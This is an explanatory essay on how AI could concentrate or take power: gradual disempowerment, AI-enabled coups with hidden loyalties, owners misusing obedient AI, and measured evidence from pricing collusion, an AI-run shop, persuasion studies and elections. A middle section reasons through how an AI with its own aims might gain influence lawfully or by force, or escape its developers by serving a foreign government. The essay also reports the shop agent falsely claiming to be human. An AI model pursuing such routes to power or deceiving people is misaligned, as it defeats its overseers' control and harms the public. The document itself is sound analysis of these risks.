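Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the others. Suppose that workers and owners in the example each spend 1 percent of their income on lobbying and political campaigns. Workers account for 60 percent of this spending before automation and 20 percent after it. Owners, who then account for the other 80 percent, can use this advantage to get laws passed that speed up automation, which lowers wages further.

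Culture influences which of these changes people will accept. Until now, every song, custom and political idea has needed people to pass it on, and a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write much of what people read and also learn from one another's writing, ideas that harm the people who hold them could still spread. People who get their news and much of their company from AI might also find it strange to want less of it. This is the most speculative part of the theory, since human culture has produced plenty of harmful ideas without AI and nobody knows whether AI would produce more.

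Rivalry between states could push governments the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. They think AI systems that do not prioritize gaining power will probably lose influence to those that do, and that this could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. A government that kept people in charge of its army might fear defeat by a faster, automated one. Its citizens might share that fear and vote for automation.

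### Coups that need fewer people

Once institutions no longer need people, a ruler or faction could deliberately exploit that. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Today, anyone who wants to seize a country or cancel its elections needs thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, some tank crews changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

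AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues worry that such systems could be loyal to a leader instead of to the law, that somebody could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that others trust, or that a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. A ruler would only have to replace enough of the army that refusals by the rest no longer mattered.

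Soldiers decide individually whether to obey an illegal order, whereas copies of the same AI model are likely to decide alike. If developers trained the model to refuse such orders and the training worked, every copy might refuse, and the country could be safer from coups than with a human army. But if someone secretly changed the training, perhaps none would. The country's safety would then depend on the few people able to retrain the model and on whoever checks their work. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties and that no small group have sole access to the most capable ones.

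A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a ruler who attempted such a coup could lose power to the AI. The ruler would have to trust the AI to seize control and could not easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system would have a very good opportunity to keep the power for itself. This risk is plausible and might deter a ruler who knew about it, but a ruler who felt sure of the AI's loyalty would be more dangerous to himself and everyone else.

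### An obedient AI and its owner

A company or ruler can use an AI to carry out a long plan only if it reliably does what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that successful alignment so creates its own danger. A misaligned AI far more capable than people may disempower humanity, but the people who direct an aligned one could use it to dominate everybody else. The paper cites the philosopher Simon Friederich, who thinks that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AI might have far more power than any present technology could give them.

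Whether an AI would help one group subjugate the rest depends largely on whom it is aligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AI that gave weight to everyone's interests would not. But the methods developers use to make AI obey them work for many different aims. A developer can use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests, or to favour the developer. A small amount of extra training can also stop a model from refusing. The company that owns a model is therefore in a much stronger position to misuse it than a customer is, because the company can retrain the model, while a customer who wants help with a crime has to trick it.

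Incomplete alignment can also change the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if it adopts its owner's present goals but keeps them when the owner changes his mind. Such an AI is less useful for a plan that the owner will have to revise, but it becomes misaligned as soon as the owner wants something else. An AI that keeps up with its owner's wishes avoids this problem, so it is better suited to a would-be dictator.

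Companies have gained the powers of a state before. After winning a battle in Bengal in 1757, the British East India Company came to rule much of India with its own taxes, courts and army. The British parliament gradually tightened its control over the company but took over its territory only in 1858, after a large rebellion. A state can therefore subdue even a company that has an army, but Britain had an army of its own that did not depend on the company. A government whose army ran on one company's AI would find it harder to give that company orders.

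### Why an AI might prefer the law to force

The physicist Garrett Lisi expects machines to gain power through companies. In Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* (2015), he points out that corporations are already nonhuman entities with legal rights, and that they do not love people but mostly obey the law. Company boards delegate decisions to computers, and he expects them to delegate more until machines run the companies. He argues that the first superintelligent machines will be expensive to run, so they will have to earn money by providing things people want. Lisi thinks this will be good for people, "at least for a while". He considers machines operated by governments much more dangerous, because governments make their own laws and compete through means such as taxation and war.

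His contrast holds only while companies have to obey laws that other people write. Companies already lobby for the laws they want, and a machine better at strategy than any human lobbyist could do so more successfully. A machine-run company might also stop needing money from customers if it owned its power stations and the robots to maintain them.

Lisi's machines obey the law because their business depends on it. But an AI that didn't care about the law could still have reasons to prefer lawful influence to force. Lawful influence is cheaper because other people pay for it. A company that profits from an AI's advice will buy the computers it runs on and defend it against critics. People are also less likely to resist a government contract than an invading army. And lawful influence can take a long time to undo. In 2008, Chicago leased its parking meters to private investors for 75 years,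 and later mayors who disliked the deal could not simply cancel it. A government would have much more to lose if it signed a similar contract for its payment system.

An AI that fails to get a law passed can try again, but it may not get another chance after a failed attack. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of success and failure means permanent shutdown, while a lawful attempt has a 5 percent chance each year and failure has no consequences. Over 20 years, the lawful route has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

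This calculation assumes that the AI will still be in use in 20 years. If developers also had a 10 percent chance of replacing it after each failed year, the lawful route's chance of success would fall to about 33 percent. Developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so a patient plan would work only if later models shared the AI's aims. An AI that expects to be replaced soon has more reason to hurry, and hurrying makes it easier to catch. The lawful route also needs human partners, because AI systems generally cannot own property. People would have to sign the contracts and hold the shares, and they could change their minds.

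An AI could also offer its services to a government. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI could send copies of itself to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Such a government might protect the AI from its developers and give it access to an army. Officials would know they were working with an AI and hope to benefit, so it would not have to recruit followers in secret. They might not realize that the AI was using them until its goals conflicted with theirs.

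### AI as a normal technology

These theories assume that AI will become capable enough to replace people in important jobs, and that institutions will let it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society through a long process that people can influence. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

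Part of their argument is that adoption takes time. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, adopting those products and adapting to them. Large language models are an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and early adoption might mean individuals using the editor to write simple apps. Testing a model does not show whether a product built with it is useful, and a useful product may still require firms to reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change their layouts and methods as well as their motors. Hospitals and courts are likely to be slower still, because mistakes there can ruin lives.

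Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and checking AI. A crane is much stronger than its operator but does not run the building site, and they expect people to find ways to supervise capable software too.

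AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, producing models so capable that present judgements about what AI cannot do will no longer matter. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if true, this is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

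The two sides disagree largely about how much a more capable AI would speed up its own adoption. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do everything a remote employee does might need only a login and a list of tasks, and it could help reorganise the firm afterwards. It could not, however, repeal a law that requires a doctor's signature, and it would still need time to earn trust in dangerous work. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore more convincing for regulated and physical work than for office work. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that readers warmed to their thesis after being disappointed by GPT-5. The thesis is mainly about what happens after a model's release, so an impressive model would not refute it either.

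Slow adoption of AI would not by itself prevent gradual disempowerment. If wages fell from 60 to 20 percent of national income over 40 years, the drop would average one percentage point a year, which people might hardly notice. But a country that votes every four years would hold ten elections in that time. A slow change gives people more chances to correct it, if they understand what is happening and still have enough influence to act.

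Human control of AI does not prevent power from becoming concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people and organisations will stay in charge, but those people could be one company's directors or one ruler's advisers. Their argument applies more directly to an AI with its own aims than to an owner who uses an obedient AI to gain power.

### Resistance

People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes scenarios of gradual decline for showing societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies also correct themselves. He borrows a comparison from a history of military technology, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

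Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect, not only on what has happened. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or vote for restrictions while employers still need them. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval of this kind, which the approach of very advanced AI could cause before the AI exists.

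This is a good objection to any scenario in which people passively lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues' theory does imply that resistance becomes less effective over time, because a strike does less damage once machines do most of the work. Early resistance would therefore matter most, and Jedlička gives a reason to expect it. But he also expects conflict, which could be destructive. A frightened government might use AI to control protesters, and a faction might seize power by promising to restore order.

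### Competition between owners

If five companies sell AI of similar quality, none of them can charge whatever it likes, and a government that distrusts one can buy from another. This competition makes a single company less likely to gain decisive power. The protection would fail if one company's AI became good enough at research to put that company far ahead of the others, or if the company kept its best systems for its own use.

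Competition does not protect people from gradual disempowerment and may speed it up. Suppose a firm keeps its human staff out of loyalty, and its products therefore cost 20 percent more than those of its automated rivals. The firm will probably lose customers until it automates or closes. A monopoly could afford to keep its staff but would have little reason to. The five AI companies might also compete for customers but cooperate in politics, since they would all benefit from low taxes on their profits.

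Competition between companies does even less to restrain a ruler, who can order any company to supply the army. A ruler is restrained by having to share control of the AI with people who can refuse to cooperate, such as judges, legislators and officers.

### The power to tax and make laws

Governments could use powers that companies lack to share out the gains from AI. In the imagined country, workers kept 42 after tax before wages fell. If wages fall to 20 and the economy stays the same size, workers keep only 14. To make up the difference and pay for the same public services, the government would have to tax owners at 57.5 percent. If the economy doubled, a rate of 16.25 percent would be enough. Redistribution is likely to be affordable if AI brings rapid growth, and much harder if AI mostly moves income from workers to owners.

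Kulveit and colleagues answer that people can use the state to correct the economy only as long as they influence the state. Owners who receive most of the country's income will have more money to spend on changing its laws. People who live on government payments also have less bargaining power than workers, who can withhold labor that their employers need. Recipients might live comfortably, like the citizens of Qatar, and still have little political influence.

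They would still have votes, which can give them a lot of influence in a country with fair elections. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half to help close a budget gap, but the payments have continued because voters value them. Citizens' income from AI would be harder to take away if they owned shares in AI companies directly, and this would be easier for a government to set up before those companies became richer than the state.

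Laws can also keep people necessary. A country could require human officers to approve the use of force, or require officials to be able to do their work without AI. These laws would cost money and might put the country at a disadvantage against its rivals, but they would help against all four holders of power. An AI, a company or a ruler would each have to persuade people who could refuse, and institutions would keep the skills they would otherwise lose in a gradual decline.

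### The power that companies already have

Other critics think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power of today's AI companies. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development focused on imagined dangers and left out present harms, including the concentration of power in a few people's hands. Jedlička writes that a small group of large companies, supported by investors and government agencies, already controls leading AI research.

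This criticism applies better to stories about a machine that escapes and attacks than to theories of gradual disempowerment or power concentration. Those theories extend concerns about present companies to a future in which those companies need fewer people. Many measures, such as enforcing competition law and protecting workers' right to organise, would help both now and later, so even a sceptic about superintelligence can support them. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

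The critics have a stronger case when a measure against one danger makes another worse. For example, a government that feared a misaligned superintelligence might allow only three licensed companies to train the most capable models. Inspectors could watch three companies more closely than three hundred, which would help them find misaligned systems. But the law would also protect those companies from new competitors, so a company that wanted fewer rivals would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly because they would concentrate power.

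## Measured influence on markets, opinion and government

The influence scenario starts when firms and officials hand work to AI systems. Economists have counted the firms that do so, and experimenters have tested how AI systems set prices, run a shop and argue about politics. Any resulting power may belong to the AI system, the company that owns it or whoever uses it. Almost all the power measured so far belongs to owners and users.

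### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a sample of American firms whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) puts the share at about 18 percent at the end of 2025. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and early May 2026, and the July figure was 22 percent. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026).

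Firms that use AI tend to be larger than those that don't. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. Workers also use AI more than their employers' answers suggest. Allen reports that about 41 percent of people in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025.

The Census figures measure adoption, the first step of the influence scenario, but provide little evidence of dependence, the second. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that lets AI approve loans, even though the bakery could stop using AI tomorrow and the bank might find that hard. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising by four points every eight months, it would reach half by early 2031, though adoption could easily speed up or stall before then.

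### High prices without an agreement

Competition keeps prices down. Sellers who secretly agree to charge more are colluding, which is illegal in most countries. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a version called autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs arrive at high prices even though nobody designed them to collude.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this with simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and kept whatever had earned the most. They measured profits on a scale where 0 percent was the profit under normal competition and 100 percent was the profit if a single owner set every price. The programs reached about 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. If two shops would each earn £100 a day by competing and £150 by acting as one, each would earn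 £142.50 at 85 percent.

The programs had learned to punish price cuts. A shop that cuts its price might earn £170 that day, £27.50 more than it otherwise would. But if the other shop responds with low prices for five days and both earn only £110 a day, the first shop loses £162.50 over those five days. After a price cut in the experiment, the programs briefly charged low prices and then gradually raised them again.

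They needed about 850,000 rounds to learn this, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day. Language models are much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), they set prices in simulated markets with few sellers and quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on prices, which were higher when it warned the model not to undermine profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Judging by their notes, the models seemed to be partly trying to avoid a price war.

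Evidence from real markets is scarcer. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues compared places with two competing stations. Profit margins did not change where only one station had adopted the software, but rose by about 28 percent where both had, starting about a year after both had adopted it. Such a delay would be expected if the programs had to learn. The researchers couldn't directly observe which stations had the software, so they inferred it from changes in how the stations set prices.

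Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in a simulated financial market. Learning programs that traded on private information earned more by not competing fully with one another, though they exchanged no messages. Some did this by threatening retaliation. Others had learned to trade too cautiously, which happened to benefit them all.

In each case the program chose the price or the trade, but its owner got the money. Perhaps no human intended this influence, and competition law is poorly suited to it because cases usually depend on an agreement between people. A regulator could still ban the software, and a petrol station can go back to setting prices by hand.

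### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

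In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Because it changed the models and the tools together, the trial can't show how much each helped. The Decoder notes that the agent remained open to manipulation and prone to legal mistakes. It was ready to lock in a price for onions to be delivered later, for example, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar agent in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

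The customers had more influence over Claudius than it had over them. The companies that had set it up took the profits and losses, and could close the shop at any time. Anthropic later let Claude agents trade goods on behalf of its staff. *Project Deal* (2026) describes an employee who allowed an agent to buy itself a present for less than $5. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Even this purchase, nominally for the agent itself, depended on a person's permission and money.

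A shop's small profit is weak evidence about whether AI could run a large company, but it shows that Lisi's machine-run businesses are no longer only a thought experiment. The improvement between the two phases took only months.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Although Claudius was easy to persuade, AI systems are good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026). Several of the researchers work at AISI.

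In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

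| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

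The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When limited to short messages at human speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants largely could not tell them apart, so honesty gives a human opponent little protection. Producing many claims quickly is a less mysterious ability than the superhuman charm that people sometimes attribute to a superintelligence.

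The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more on average, and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers normally work face to face, so they may have been less persuasive than usual in a text conversation.

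Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 re-rated the policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

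In these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue, so the user controlled its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could also control it. If both sides of a campaign use the same company's model, that company can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. None of the experiments tested a machine with political aims of its own, although such a machine could use the same skill.

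### Persuasion outside the laboratory

The participants in these studies had agreed to spend about a quarter of an hour talking to a stranger, which voters usually haven't. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of getting people to listen. They found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign adverts, and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning.

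At those prices, a campaign could persuade 100,000 people for $4.8 million to $7.4 million instead of $10 million. But in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, so the campaign would need to hold about 770,000 conversations. They think ordinary methods are much easier to use on that scale. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and both the models and people's willingness to talk to them have changed since.

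People's choice of candidate also seems harder to change than their opinions on policy. In an experiment Scientific American describes, more than 2,000 American adults talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by a couple of points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, one of the researchers, considers this substantially more than campaign adverts achieve.

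A few studies have looked at people in their everyday lives. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users awards from accounts that appeared to be human or bot, praising qualities such as their logic or moral integrity. The awards encouraged users to talk to one another directly. But Oda and colleagues conclude that people online may be resilient to such simple manipulation. They warn that a bot able to hold a conversation might be more effective.

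There is some evidence that AI can change people's opinions. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users award a mark to anyone who changes their mind. A draft of their results reported that the AI earned these marks several times as often as human commenters. The researchers did not publish the study after users and moderators objected to the deception. Many human comments in the forum are quick replies, so outperforming them is easier than outperforming debate champions.

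Older campaigns suggest that much of the persuasive effect measured in an experiment can disappear in a real election. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that a Texas campaign aimed at about 148,000 sceptical conservatives, which used videos, texts and postcards to explain how officials protect elections, failed to increase their trust. Neither campaign used a chatbot, and an AI that people consult every day would have far more opportunities to influence them than a postcard. Nobody has yet measured how repeated conversations over several years affect someone's opinions.

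### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on a government website. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella's reply to critics, shown on a screen in parliament, was that it had no relatives to favour.

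Diella had much less power than this suggests. The decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), Rama later said the government was delegating only the fast processing of data, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* notes that Diella would not handle procurement alone.

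Prosecutors then placed the head of the agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in an investigation that includes allegations of rigged tenders. In a separate case, they accused the deputy prime minister of violating equal treatment in public tenders, and the Constitutional Court suspended her in February 2026. El País does not report a conviction, but the accusations show what was wrong with the idea of an incorruptible minister. A system can favour the relatives of whoever writes its instructions or chooses its data, even though it has none of its own.

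More than a year after the appointment, AI had apparently not taken over any tenders. In October 2026, the economy minister announced that its use in public procurement would begin that autumn (Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026)). So far, Diella's measurable influence is that of a spokesperson, and that influence is Rama's. Diella has presented the government's plan for centralised purchasing in a video message, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports.

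### Officials, legislators and soldiers

Less conspicuous uses of AI have had more effect on government. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário chose the subject and decided to submit the text, so most of the influence was his. But he said the 30-day deadline for replacing a stolen meter originated with ChatGPT, so the program had a small influence too, and the other councillors didn't know this when they voted.

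In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Critics worried about whose views he was getting. A chatbot does not control a head of government who reads its answer among many briefings, but if hundreds of officials ask the same model, its mistakes and its maker's preferences could reach all of them at once.

In 2024 the British government gave an AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A later evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that such savings had made its staff more productive. Workers who save time but don't get more done could presumably manage without the assistant, so this counts as adoption with little dependence.

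A case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs was more serious. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a programmer working for the Trump administration had used AI to decide which of the department's contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. The program looked only at the beginning of each document. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Officials said staff reviewed the results. The department cancelled at least some of the listed contracts. The programmer wrote the instructions and his superiors wanted the cuts, so the influence was theirs, but the AI's errors affected which contracts might be cut.

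Armed forces also delegate decisions less serious than nuclear command to machines. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 American soldiers using a system called Maven could handle roughly as many targets as 2,000 people had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some Ukrainian drones can follow a target by themselves after an operator picks it, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. The operator still makes the main decision in such cases.

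Human control is more doubtful where the machine proposes the targets. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had flagged. The Israeli military disputes such accounts. At that rate, one officer could approve 180 people as targets in an hour. The officer would formally have the final say, but would in practice leave most of the choice to the program and to the commanders who set its threshold. The army would also depend more on the program, because an officer who examined the evidence on each person would fall far behind.

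### The companies' money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers can also use money to seek political power. Two groups led the spending on AI policy in the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light national regulation instead of separate state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the group had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight and had raised $80 million, half from Anthropic.

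| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

In these results from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future had the higher win rate, at 85 percent compared with 59 percent. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its support. News organisations had also not yet called two of its races.

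Results in individual races suggest that political spending achieved less than the donors hoped. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million against him. In South Carolina, two committees that support the AI industry spent a combined $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She was defeated in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

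*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose businesses include xAI, spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly all the statewide races. His aims went well beyond AI policy. Two thirds of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and some candidates won by campaigning against the industry.

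The winners did not always do what their backers wanted, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed. Some of its adverts don't mention AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes one that praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only investment in American technology. That advert did not persuade voters about AI policy, but it could still help to elect someone who would vote on it.

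Money may work better for blocking laws than for passing them. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry needs to win over only a minority of senators to block it. A failed bill attracts much less attention than a lost election, which makes this influence harder to measure.

Companies also help to shape the rules that do pass. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813, a bill that AI companies have supported, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm their models caused. Private certifiers could bring expertise that the state lacks. But if developers choose and pay them, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with risky mortgage investments before 2008.

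In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies gave up little by signing, since no court can enforce the accord and a company that later ignored it would face only some embarrassment. Trump had his own reasons for opposing binding rules, and the companies disagree about how strict the law should be, so the accord doesn't prove that the industry controls AI policy.

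Owners hold all this power, and they would hold it even if their products were much less capable. This supports worries about the concentration of power more than worries about machines. The election results also suggest voters can still punish an industry they dislike.

### Which steps have happened

Adoption has clearly begun in business, government and war. Dependence is harder to establish, because people who use a tool every day may be able to give it up. A natural experiment came in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. In their first analysis, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, perhaps because many got around the block. Their later analysis found that less experienced programmers did more and better work just after the block began,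 while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither result suggests deep dependence, but AI did far less of a programmer's work in 2023 than it does now.

Some organisations have also gone back to using people for work they had given to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. The next year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered and began hiring people again. Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

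Governments take longer to reverse a mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automatically calculated how much welfare recipients owed the state. It used simple averaging, not AI, and many of the debts were wrong. The government abandoned the scheme only after a court case in 2019, and later agreed to repay hundreds of thousands of people. Officials had ignored warnings for years, but they still had the legal power, money and staff to stop the scheme. Nobody has documented a case in which a country or large company tried to withdraw an AI system and couldn't.

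A survey of adoption would not detect that point. A hospital could test for it by running one ward without AI for a week each year and recording the errors, delays and extra cost. If the cost rose every year, the hospital would be losing its ability to go back to working without AI. A ministry could probably return to human staff if this cost 2 percent of its annual budget, but not if it cost 60 percent.

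The clearest evidence that people had lost the power to reverse their reliance on AI would be a failed attempt to stop using it. Suppose a parliament voted to stop using AI to assess taxes, and two years later the tax authority still couldn't manage without it. One such case might only show poor planning, but the same failure in several countries, with adequate budgets and officials who wanted the change to succeed, would be strong evidence of that loss. Governments rarely try to withdraw a system that seems to work, so this evidence might not appear until a system had already gone wrong.

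## What experts and the public believe

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten humanity. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, about half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. Both results depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### Polls of the American public

Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults for Reuters in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. Daily Maverick's *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reports that 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future* reports that 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure.

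In Politico's poll of September 2026, Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The question was different, but the total was similar, with 63 percent seeing at least a moderate risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it would almost certainly happen, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Interfax reports that 15 percent saw very little risk, 7 percent saw none and 15 percent could not say. "Moderate" might mean a 5 percent chance to one person and 40 percent to another, and without that group the total falls to 37 percent.

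The Politico poll came two months after the Hugging Face breach and within a week of a widely reported resignation at Anthropic. The news may have raised the figure, but concern was already high. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent of respondents to an October 2025 YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The table compares these polls with two others from 2026, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

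| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% agreed |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
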